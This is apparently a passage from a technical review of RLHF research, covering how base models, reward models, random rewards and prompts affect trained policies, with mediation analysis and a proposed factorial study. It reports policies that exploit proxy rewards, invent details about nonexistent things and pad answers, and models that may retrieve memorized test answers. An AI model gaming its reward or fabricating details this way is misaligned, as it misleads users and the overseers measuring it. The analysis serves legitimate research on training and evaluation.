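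The gap was widest early in training and narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps, as the Gemma reward model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama one for words such as "families". The gap stopped shrinking after about a third of the training but hadn't closed.

Training on more pairs narrowed the gap. The researchers tried between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, and the Llama and Gemma reward models needed about 100,000 to become close. The source of the pairs made little difference. But reward models built from Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write.

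Larger base models don't seem to solve the problem. The log ratio that DPO uses as a reward can also compare two finished language models, because it gives the reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues used a version of it, weighted to ignore words that neither model would write, to compare 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the reward that would turn the Gemma model into the Llama one was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in every pair. The difference generally grew with model size.

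The crossed experiment trained its Qwen reward model on only 3,000 preference pairs, far fewer than Christian and colleagues needed to make their Llama and Gemma reward models converge, so pretraining may be why it scores confident details highly. The preference data may then have contributed little to the 75-point difference in fabrication, even though the reward model caused it. However, Christian and colleagues studied mostly one-word answers and didn't train policies on their reward models. Their experiments show that a reward model inherits its base model's biases, but not how much those biases affect a policy trained on it.

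### The same two rewards, three starting policies

Training with checkable rewards is not RLHF, but it allows a more direct test of the starting policy because it needs no reward model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) used a single problem from AIME, a difficult math competition. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward the correct answer and another away from it. They then applied reinforcement learning to the original and both copies, with either a sparse reward, which gave credit only for the right final answer, or a dense one, which also gave credit for intermediate steps.

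| Starting policy | Solved before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Original | 4% | 10% | 92% |
| Trained toward the answer | 27% | 86% | 87% |

The advantage of the better reward over the sparse one depended on the starting policy. It was 0 percentage points for a policy that never produced a correct answer for either reward to reinforce, and 1 point for a policy that already produced correct answers so often that the sparse reward was enough. It was 82 points for a policy between these two, which produced some correct answers, but too few for the sparse reward to be enough.

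The size of these differences comes from the experiment's design. The researchers tailored the dense reward to the solution of one problem, and no reward model trained on general preferences would be as informative. But the pattern suggests why a comparison of two reward models on one starting policy may not hold for another. An improvement to a reward model can appear to make no difference because the policy is too weak to benefit from it or strong enough not to need it.

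### When the reward contains no information

An extreme way to test how much the reward contributes is to replace it with coin flips. In theory, training should then achieve nothing, because every response has the same average reward. The optimal policy under a KL penalty is the starting policy, and the updates cancel on average, apart from the effects of clipping.

Random rewards sometimes improve a model substantially. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for math, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole 29.1-point gain would seem to come from the correct rewards, although only 7.7 points of it depended on their being correct.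 Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

Partly wrong rewards also affect some models much more than others. According to the same survey, reversing the rewards for 40 percent of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by only about 4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. This is a problem for the field because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

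Experiments with random rewards show how much a policy can change when the reward carries no information about the response. They don't show the effect of a bad reward model. A bad reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so a policy can learn to produce the responses it happens to score highly.

Researchers disagree about where the gains come from. The original explanation was clipping, which holds back rare tokens more than common ones and so might strengthen habits the policy already has. One such habit in Qwen's math models is reasoning by writing code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by turning clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved, so clipping is not necessary for the gains. The model often did better than with clipping, which had affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens.

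Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of them word for word or nearly so, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. On a benchmark of problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

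Part of the gain may also be an artifact of how the researchers measured the starting point. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that wrapping questions in Qwen's official chat format sharply lowers the accuracy of its base models. A base model tested this way has an artificially low starting score, so almost any training that adapts it to the format will look like progress. This would fit the paper's finding that random rewards barely helped the instruction-tuned version of the same math model, which had already been trained on the format.

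Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help policies that are already strong. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a Llama model, previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. A smaller Qwen math model, which might also have been trained on the test problems, didn't improve in the same way. But they note that the Llama model's base and teacher models both show signs of having been trained on MATH-500. Their results show that memorization isn't enough to produce the gains and that the effect isn't unique to Qwen, but not that the effect can occur without memorization.

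Their mathematical argument also leaves a gap. Suppose that a policy writes G responses to a prompt and n of them are correct. With correct rewards, the correct responses' rewards exceed the group average by a total of

n(G − n)/G

With random rewards this total is zero on average, so the formula also gives the average useful signal lost to random rewards. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong policy loses less than one that is right half the time. The loss is also 1.75 when 2 are correct, but Chen and colleagues show that less of a strong policy's loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. This could explain why training a strong policy on random rewards does little damage. It doesn't explain why the policy would improve, since the average signal is zero however strong the policy is.

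### Identical responses and identical rewards

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the policy from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They had each checkpoint write a set of responses to arithmetic problems, assigned the responses random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on both sets, with 16 runs per combination.

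| Who wrote the responses | Who learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

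Changing the learner adds 7.4 points to the average gain, changing the source of the responses adds 5.8, and the interaction is 3.5. The learner's effect can't come from differences in the rewards or responses, because both learners received the same ones. Memorized answers can't be the whole explanation either, because the researchers generated the problems themselves.

Luck affects these averages a great deal. In the second row, one run rose by 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The fourth row is stronger evidence, because its average gain would still be nearly 12 points without its best run.

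Mao and colleagues also compared random with correct rewards at different stages of OLMo 2's training. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither kind raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. By the end of the main pretraining, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points and random ones by 4.3. The gap between them grew from almost nothing to 75 points, although the rewards hadn't changed. A later checkpoint gained 26.8 points from random rewards, but four of its eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three.

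A policy's initial accuracy is a poor predictor of how much it will improve with training. Two OLMo checkpoints both began at 3.5 percent, but when trained with the same correct rewards, their best runs reached 8.5 and 55 percent. Matching starting policies on accuracy can therefore leave differences between them as large as those left by matching reward models on accuracy.

### The prompts

Prompts can affect the outcome even when they contain no question. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every math question with random tokens and trained a later OLMo 2 checkpoint on random rewards. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve the math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, no run ever exceeded 23 percent. The instruction alone was apparently enough to elicit mathematical responses, which the random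 rewards could then sometimes strengthen.

Clay and colleagues varied how many kinds of prompt the policy trained on, again with random rewards.

| Starting policy | 100 math prompts | 10,000 varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math accuracy rose | Little change on one math benchmark, a decline on another |
| OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning | Grade-school math fell from 86% to about 32%, while general knowledge and instruction following fell by 2 or 3 points | All three collapsed |

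They conclude that training on a narrow set of prompts makes a policy more certain of what it already tends to do, while training on a broad set gradually erases what it has learned. The damage to OLMo 3 fits the claim about broad sets, since narrow training mostly harmed the subject it covered. But the narrow sets also had a hundredth as many prompts, so the policy saw each one far more often, and the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of repetition.

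The fall in OLMo 3's math accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Clay and colleagues' explanation. They expect narrow training to help when the policy already tends to answer correctly, and this policy answered 86 percent of the grade-school problems correctly before training. The theory that random rewards help strong policies doesn't explain the fall any better. The 100 training prompts may have been much harder than the test, in which case training could have made the policy more certain of wrong methods. Testing the policy on problems as hard as the training prompts, both before and after training, would help settle this.

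## How much of an effect passes through the reward model?

In the crossed experiment by Wang and colleagues, the policy built from Qwen, with a reward model also built from Qwen, invented details about nonexistent things 97 percent of the time. The rate was 30 percent when both were built from Llama. Comparing only these two policies would show that the base model changes the rate by 67 percentage points, but not how much of that change comes through the reward model.

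Mediation analysis divides a cause's effect on an outcome into an indirect effect, which passes through a mediator, and a direct effect, which is the rest. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that then changes the outcome. Here the cause is the choice of base model, the mediator is the reward model, and the outcome is the policy's behavior. The direct effect comes mainly through the starting policy.

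### Four ways to define the effect

Let Y(b, r) be the outcome when a policy built from base model b trains against reward model r, and let R(b) be the reward model built from b. With Q for Qwen and L for Llama, the effects of moving from Qwen to Llama are:

| Effect | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(L, R(L)) − Y(Q, R(Q)) | Policy and reward model |
| Controlled direct | Y(L, r) − Y(Q, r) | Policy only, with any chosen reward model r |
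| Natural direct | Y(L, R(Q)) − Y(Q, R(Q)) | Policy only, with the Qwen reward model |
| Natural indirect | Y(Q, R(L)) − Y(Q, R(Q)) | Reward model only, with the Qwen policy |

Each effect is an average over repeated training runs. Robins and Greenland began the formal study of such effects in 1992, and Pearl extended it to causal graphs in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

Pearl explains the difference between controlled and natural effects with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug causes headaches, so one patient takes aspirin only when on the drug. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect with aspirin held at the amount this patient takes without the drug. That amount is zero, so the effect is zero. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect with aspirin held at whatever dose the doctor chooses, and at a normal dose the drug works. There is no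 controlled indirect effect, because fixing the mediator blocks the indirect path and leaves only the direct one.

### An outcome that doctors can't observe

The natural indirect effect depends on Y(Q, R(L)), which combines parts of two pipelines. In medicine, the equivalent is how well a patient would recover without the drug while taking as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Doctors can learn that amount only by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, point out that nobody ever observes this outcome for any patient.

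Assigning the drug at random doesn't solve the problem. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto show that when the mediator and the outcome are both binary, the results of such an experiment are always compatible with an average indirect effect of zero. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the indirect effect is positive or negative.

However, a developer can build a reward model from Llama, store it as a file and use it to train a Qwen policy, so Y(Q, R(L)) can be measured in an ordinary experiment. In the crossed experiment it was 17 percent.

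This exchange closely resembles what Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto call a crossover design. Each person receives one treatment while researchers record the mediator, then receives the other treatment while researchers hold the mediator at its recorded value. The design works only if the first treatment has no lasting effect and the mediator has the same effect whether it arises naturally or researchers impose it. Both assumptions are doubtful for people, who may remember the first treatment or notice the manipulation. They are much safer for language models, because every training run can start from the same saved policy, and the same reward model gives a response the same score whichever pipeline it came from.

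The developer still has to decide what counts as part of the reward model. Wang and colleagues used one chat format for all their models and put all the scores on a common scale. If each pipeline normally had its own scaling or β, exchanging the weights alone would transfer only part of the reward signal.

Retraining a reward model with a new seed also produces a slightly different model. Pearl shows that, in simple cases, the natural direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how often each value of the mediator occurs under the original condition. This holds only if chance variation in the mediator is independent of chance variation in the outcome. A team can ensure this by training several reward models from each base model and pairing them with policy seeds at random. Wang and colleagues used only one reward model from each base model, so their results describe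 the effect of exchanging those two reward models.

### The same change in two orders

We can split the total effect by changing either the reward model or the policy first. The next table shows both splits, calculated from the published averages.

| Outcome | Total effect | Reward model first: indirect | Then policy: direct | Policy first: direct | Then reward model: indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
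| Invented details | −67 points | −80 | +13 | +3 | −70 |
| Questions left unanswered | +88 points | +57 | +31 | 0 | +88 |
| Response length | +133 tokens | +427 | −294 | −112 | +245 |
| Capture index, end of training | +0.25 | +0.02 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Capture index, KL distance of 4 | +0.03 | −0.28 | +0.31 | +0.31 | −0.28 |

In either order, most of the change in invented details passes through the reward model, but most of the change in the final capture index does not. The amounts depend on the order because the policy and the reward model interact. For invented details, they interact partly because a rate can't exceed 100 percent. With the Qwen reward model, the Qwen policy already invented details 97 percent of the time, so switching to a Llama policy could add at most 3 points. With the Llama reward model, there was room for the switch to add 13.

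The order matters more for unanswered questions. Changing the policy first has no effect, so the whole 88-point increase passes through the reward model. If the reward model changes first, 31 of those points are a direct effect.

The natural direct and indirect effects both start from the all-Qwen pipeline, so they generally don't add up to the total effect. For invented details, the direct effect is +3 points and the indirect effect is −80, which sum to −77, but the total is −67. Pearl proves that the total equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change, from Llama back to Qwen. That reverse effect is 17 − 30 = −13 points, so the total is −80 − (−13) = −67.

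*Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects* (2023) criticizes the natural indirect effect for depending on the reference condition in this way. This matters little to a team that already has a pipeline. If it uses Qwen throughout, it can expect −80 points from replacing only the reward model and +3 from replacing only the policy. But someone who wants a single figure for the reward model's contribution has no reason to prefer either order. Averaging over the two orders gives −75 for the reward model and +8 for the policy, the same as the main effects in the factorial analysis, but splitting the interaction evenly is only a convention.

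Percentages can be even more misleading. The reward model accounts for 119 percent of the change in invented details if it changes first, and for 321 percent of the change in length. These figures exceed 100 percent because the direct effect works in the opposite direction.

At a KL distance of 4, the policy and the reward model each change the capture index by about 0.3, but in opposite directions, so moving everything to Llama barely changes it. A researcher following a popular procedure from psychology (Baron and Kenny, 1986) would stop here, because it involves testing for a mediator only if the total effect isn't zero. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that this check is unnecessary, since an indirect effect can exist without a total effect.

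### What equal accuracy changes

A developer who moves a pipeline from Qwen to Llama would normally train the new reward model on the same preference data as the old one. Trained on 20,000 pairs, the Qwen reward models in the experiment averaged 86.6 percent accuracy and the Llama ones 79.7 percent. The crossed experiment instead matched the two reward models on accuracy.

The −80 points measure the effect of exchanging two equally accurate reward models with different preferences. This is not the full indirect effect of changing the base model, because an ordinary switch to Llama could also make the policy worse by making the reward model less accurate, and matching accuracy excludes that effect.

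This matters most for the capture index. In other experiments, Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on more pairs produced less rent, the part of the proxy reward not matched by gold reward. A Qwen reward model trained on 20,000 pairs would therefore probably have given a capture index below 0.41, and switching to Llama would have raised it by more than 0.02 through the reward model.

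Matching the reward models' accuracy also meant training the Llama one on far more data than the Qwen one, which may explain part of the 80 points. Training the Qwen policy against a Llama reward model trained on the same 3,000 pairs as the Qwen one would help separate the effect of the data from that of the base model, although the two reward models would then differ in accuracy.

The experiment also blocked the route from the starting policy to the reward model through the preference data, because every reward model trained on the same mix of responses from Qwen, Llama and OLMo. A team could include this route by swapping the preference data too, for example by training a Llama reward model on responses from a Qwen policy. Pearl calls the effect along a chosen route a path-specific effect and shows that some of these effects can't be estimated from data even without confounding. In RLHF,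 a team can often produce these effects directly, because most stages output a file that the team can swap for another.

### Estimating an effect without an exchange

When researchers can't exchange the mediator, they have to make assumptions about it. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto call theirs sequential ignorability. It has two parts:

- Among units with the same background characteristics, the treatment is as good as random.
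- Among units with the same treatment and the same background characteristics, the mediator is also as good as random.

An experiment can guarantee the first part but not the second. In their example, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented it as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the second report cared more about public order and tended to be less tolerant of the rally. The researchers assigned the reports at random, but not the students' attitudes. A student's political ideology could affect both concern for order and tolerance of the Klan, which would make it look as though one caused the other.

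If the assumption holds and the relationships are linear, two regressions are enough. Let T be 0 or 1 for the treatment:

M = α₂ + β₂T + error

Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + κTM + error

The indirect effect is β₂(γ + tκ), where t is the treatment level at which we hold the direct path. If κ is zero, the order doesn't matter, and the indirect effect is β₂γ, the treatment's effect on the mediator times the mediator's effect on the outcome.

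No one seems to have published a formal mediation analysis of an RLHF pipeline. In related work, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mediation analysis to study how a tutor that uses reinforcement learning affects students. The tutor's total effect on scores was an increase of 0.162. The estimated indirect effect through the time students spent was 0.193, and the direct effect was −0.031, with a confidence interval that includes zero. In a separate analysis, the estimated indirect effect through the number of attempts was 0.153.

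The two indirect effects add up to 0.346, more than twice the total effect. Students who spend more time also make more attempts, so the analyses largely count the same effect twice. The same would happen in an RLHF study that analyzed response length and formatting separately and added the results. Because study time wasn't assigned at random, a student's motivation could also explain part of both estimates.

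A sensitivity analysis tests how much such a confounder would matter. Researchers assume an unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome, then recalculate the indirect effect for different strengths of that confounder. If a weak confounder could eliminate the effect, the result is fragile. The tutoring study includes such an analysis. However, the method Imai, Keele and Yamamoto propose covers only confounders that exist before the treatment.

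### Mediators that training produces

In RLHF, many of the most important confounders arise during training. Suppose a new reward model makes a policy add one more example to each answer. Each example adds 50 tokens and improves the answer by 2 points, but length itself has no effect on quality. Among policies trained with the same reward model, those that use more examples write longer and better answers, so a regression attributes 0.04 points to each extra token. At 50 extra tokens, the estimated indirect effect through length is 2 points, the new reward model's whole effect, although the true indirect effect is zero.

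Measuring the number of examples and adding it to the regression would fix this simple case. But Imai, Keele and Yamamoto explain that adjusting for a confounder that the treatment affects isn't enough in general. Estimating the natural indirect effect would then require a further assumption, such as that the treatment's direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator. A reward model that rewards useful detail in long answers and padding in short ones would violate that assumption.

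KL distance has this problem too, and it also doesn't determine the policy. A team can shorten the distance by stopping early, raising β or lowering the learning rate, and each can give a different policy at the same distance. "The outcome at a KL distance of 4" is therefore not well defined until the team specifies how it will reach that distance. Comparisons at equal distance estimate a controlled direct effect only for the chosen method.

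This limits what we can learn from the crossed experiment about the direct effect on the capture index. By the end of training, the Llama policies' KL distances averaged 179 and 261 with the two reward models, compared with 112 and 119 for the Qwen policies. The Llama policies' higher index could be partly due to moving further. But the direct effect was already 0.31 when the policies were compared at an equal distance of 4, so distance can't explain the effect at that stage.

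Reward spread is easier to manipulate, because a developer can multiply all the scores by a constant without changing how they rank responses. In the separate experiment on edited reward models, equalizing the spreads cut the extra KL distance under the widest-spread edits by a third to a half, which is direct evidence that spread was a mediator. But the rescaling equalized the spreads only at the start, and they could diverge again as the policies changed.

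Training also repeats the causal chain many times. Longer responses at step 100 change which responses the reward model scores next, and those scores affect length and quality at step 200. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis*, divide this kind of effect into four parts: immediate and delayed direct effects, and immediate and delayed mediated effects. They applied the method to phone notifications meant to improve the mood of medical interns, partly by encouraging exercise and sleep. The delayed effects were statistically significant and made up most of the total, while neither immediate effect was significant. An analysis of RLHF that related each step's length only to quality at the same step could likewise miss most of the effect.

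### Giving one policy another policy's lengths

Interventional effects avoid some of these difficulties. They use a mediator value drawn at random from those that occur under the other treatment, whereas the natural indirect effect uses the exact value that each unit would have had under that treatment. Researchers can therefore adjust for confounders that the treatment affects, as long as they measure them.

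For example, suppose that a new reward model raises the share of long answers from 30 to 70 percent, with the following gold rewards.

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| New reward model | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.14 |

The total gain is 0.31. If only 30 percent of the new policy's answers were long, its average would be 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.06. By this calculation, 0.08 of the gain passes through length and 0.23 does not. But giving the old policy the new mix of lengths would raise its average by only 0.04, so interventional effects can also depend on the order in which the policy and the lengths are changed.

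Reweighting existing answers like this is valid only if, after adjusting for measured confounders, long and short answers differ in no other way that affects quality. Difficult questions often need longer answers, so a study should at least compare answers to the same prompt.

Ge and colleagues explain that researchers can draw the mediator either from its overall distribution or from its distribution given each unit's circumstances. Drawing it given each unit's circumstances divides the total effect as natural effects do, while drawing it from the overall distribution defines a different pair of effects. RLHF researchers would therefore have to specify whether they draw a response's length from all the old policy's responses or only from its responses to that prompt.

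### Does RLHF work by making answers longer?

Response length became the best-known candidate mediator in RLHF after *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied reward models trained on three public preference datasets. It found that much of the policies' gain in reward came from longer responses. It also found that policies trained with a reward based only on length achieved most of the same downstream improvement over the starting policy.

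The second result shows that length was enough to produce most of the improvement on the evaluations of the time, but not that the original reward models produced their improvement through length. The result also depends on the evaluator. The two gold reward models in the crossed experiment did not favor longer responses, and the shorter response won 55.6 percent of the preference pairs they labelled.

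It might seem enough to show that a reward model makes responses longer and that longer responses score better. But averages can hide which prompts each effect applies to. Imai, in the slides *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (2022), gives numbers for which both links are positive and the indirect effect is negative. The same numbers can describe ten equally common prompts:

| Prompts | Effect of new reward model on length | Effect of a long answer on quality | Effect through length |
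|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Short becomes long | Worse | Worse |
| 1 | Long becomes short | Worse | Better |
| 6 | None | Better | None |

The new reward model raises the share of long answers by 20 percentage points. Making every answer long instead of short would raise the share of good answers by 20 points. But the reward model lowers the share of good answers by 20 points through its effect on length, because it mostly lengthens answers that should be short.

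Wang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by estimating the role of length within individual prompts. At each validation step, they compared the responses that policies from three seeds gave to the same prompt and measured how much rent rose with the logarithm of length. They then multiplied this slope by the growth in log length over training. For the Qwen policy with the Llama reward model, average length grew from 218 to 847 tokens, an increase of 1.36 in log length. The slope was about 0.10, so length was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations of rent, or 30 percent of the increase in rent. The share was 22 percent for both matched pairs and 14 percent for the Llama policy with the Qwen reward model.

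These estimates are correlational and overlap with the effects of formatting. A seed that led to longer responses probably led to other differences too. Gold reward rose slightly with length for the Qwen policies but fell for the Llama policies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Qwen policies added detail while the Llama policies added filler. If so, making responses 100 tokens longer would be a different intervention for each policy.

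*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats length, bullet points and a confident tone as spurious mediators. In its causal graph, they affect the reward model's score but have no arrow to what people want. This describes padding reasonably well, but it assumes that extra length can't be useful elaboration. It would also rule out the finding, from the experiment on edited reward models, that deleting headers lowered gold reward.

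Penalizing length doesn't isolate its effect either. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty also changed the policy's confidence and factual accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from shorter answers and how much from the other ways the policy avoided the penalty.

### Could raters' working conditions reach the policy?

An effect in the preference data can start with the people who label it. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Their numbers are illustrative, and they don't measure the effect in any RLHF system. They note that evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from ranking a model's responses.

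Their model has three steps. Suppose that 20 percent of labels come from raters under strain, and that strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The preference rate in the whole dataset then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 3 points, say from 50 to 53 percent. A reward model that fits this rate exactly gives the validating response

log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12

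more points than the other. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(0.12/β), which is 1.13 when β = 1 and 3.3 when β = 0.1. If the starting policy writes such responses 10 percent of the time and they all get the same extra reward, the rate rises to 11 percent in the first case and 27 percent in the second.

More labels wouldn't remove the bias, because its direction is consistent. Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

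The hypothesis is easier to test than most claims about mediators, because raters' judgments normally reach the policy only through the reward model. Two groups of raters could label the same pairs under different conditions. A team could then train a reward model on each set of labels, and train a copy of the same starting policy against each reward model. Any difference between the policies beyond ordinary variation would have passed through the reward model. In a real pipeline, the conditions could also affect the policy directly if the same raters wrote the example answers for supervised fine-tuning.

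Comparing finished assistants from different companies would be much less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company might deliberately make its assistant emotionally engaging or change its behavior with a system prompt. Testing their most direct prediction, that raters' preferences shift as the raters see more disturbing content, requires records that only the companies have.

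### Looking inside the reward model

Developers might also want to know which part of a reward model produces an effect. Interpretability researchers study this by examining a network's internal calculations. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) adapts their methods to reward models and finds that two common measures of a component's importance disagree.

Each layer of a typical reward model contains an attention component, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward component, which processes it further. The input and the outputs of all these components add up to a final vector h. The score is r = w·h + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant, so it can be split into one term per component, a term for the input and the constant. Attribution reads each component's contribution from its term. Patching instead replaces a component's output for the preferred response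 with its output for the rejected one, reruns the later layers and measures how much the score changes.

Nadaf compared attribution with patching on two reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 64 components. The rank correlation between a component's attribution and its patching effect averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. On a helpfulness example, the first model's last feed-forward component had the largest attribution, at 5.6 points, but patching its first feed-forward component had the largest effect, at 30.3 points.

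Attribution and patching disagree partly because attribution measures only a component's direct contribution to the final sum, while patching also includes its indirect effects through later layers. An early component can therefore have a large patching effect but a small attribution. Nadaf explains the small patching effects of late components by redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate for the change. But the last feed-forward component has no later layers that could compensate for it. Perhaps exchanging its outputs changes little because it adds a similar amount to the scores of both responses.

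The evidence is limited because the comparison used one pair of responses for each of three categories per reward model. Three of the six correlations were statistically significant, and all three were negative. Neither method involves training a policy, so even a reliable patching result would show only which components affect the score of a particular response. Nadaf suggests editing a reward model to stop it rewarding a trait such as agreement and then training a policy against it, but hasn't yet run that experiment.

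## How should a study that separates all these causes be built?

None of the experiments described so far varied the reward model, starting policy, optimizer and KL penalty together while also training several reward models from each recipe. The illustrative design below would do so, using models small enough for a university group to train.

| Factor | First level (−) | Second level (+) |
|---|---|---|
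| Preference data | 20,000 pairs | 80,000 pairs |
| Reward model's base | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Policy's base | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Optimizer | RLOO | GRPO |
| β | 0.005 | 0.02 |

With two settings each, these five factors have 32 combinations, but a half fraction of resolution V needs only 16. The team labels each factor's settings + and −, and uses the larger β whenever the signs of the other four factors multiply to +. Estimating the overall average, five main effects and ten two-factor interactions uses all 16 averages, so the team has to repeat runs to estimate noise.

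The preference data and the reward model's base together define four recipes for a reward model. The team trains three reward models from each recipe, changing only the random seed, for 12 in total. Each recipe appears in four of the 16 combinations. In each combination, the team trains two policies against every reward model from that recipe, using different reinforcement learning seeds. That makes eight policies per reward model and 96 policy training runs.

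### Ninety-six runs but only twelve reward models

Suppose a farmer has 12 fields, irrigates half of them and plants the same eight varieties of wheat in each. The 96 plots are good evidence about the varieties, because every field contains all eight, but much weaker evidence about irrigation, because a fertile field raises the yield of all eight of its plots. Statisticians call this a split-plot design.

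In the RLHF study, the reward models are the fields. If one of them happens to overrate lists, all eight of its policies may write too many, and running more policies against it won't reveal whether the recipe or the seed is responsible. A mixed model, like the one Boquet and colleagues used for image classifiers, can give each source of chance its own term:

result = μ_c + u_m + v_cm + e

Here μ_c is the average for combination c of the five factors, and u_m is how much reward model m shifts all its policies compared with other reward models from the same recipe. v_cm is a shift that the reward model causes only in combination c, and e is the noise of a single reinforcement learning run.

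Let σ_u and σ_e be the standard deviations of u and e, and ignore v for now. With M reward models and N runs, the standard errors of the main effects are

2·√(σ_u²/M + σ_e²/N) for the preference data and the reward model's base

2·√(σ_e²/N) for the policy's base, the optimizer and β

If both standard deviations are 1 percentage point, the first formula gives a standard error of 0.61 points for the 96-run design, compared with 0.29 if all 96 runs are wrongly treated as independent. The correct 95 percent confidence interval is widened further by having only 8 degrees of freedom (12 reward models minus four recipes). It extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, compared with 0.6 in the mistaken analysis. The mistaken analysis would therefore make a 1-point effect of the preference data look well established when it could easily be chance.

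| Reward models | Reinforcement learning seeds | Runs | Standard error, reward-model factors | Standard error, other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 48 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 2 | 96 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 4 | 192 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 1 | 96 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Doubling the number of reward models improves the estimates of the reward-model factors a lot, while doubling the number of policies per reward model hardly improves them. Reward models also take little compute to train. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues used 33 GPU-hours to train 39 reward models, less than one hour each, and 362 GPU-hours for 12 reinforcement learning runs of 600 steps, about 30 hours each. A team interested mainly in reward models should therefore train 24 of them and use one reinforcement learning seed for most combinations. Repeating some runs with a second seed is still worthwhile,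 because v and e can't be separated without any repeats.

Most interactions can be estimated without this loss of precision. For example, to estimate how the effect of preference data depends on β, the team compares two values of β under the same reward model, so u cancels out. The exception is the interaction between the preference data and the reward model's base, because both are fixed when the reward model is trained.

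We can estimate σ_e from the crossed experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, but the experiment gives no information about σ_u because it includes only one reward model from each base.

### How large is the chance variation?

One percentage point is a reasonable guess for σ_e. In the other runs by Wang and colleagues, which used methods to limit overoptimization, the standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was mostly between 0.4 and 1.9 points. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three training runs of a much larger model, with 35 billion parameters, using outcome rewards instead of a reward model. The success rates were 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent, a standard deviation of 1.0 points.

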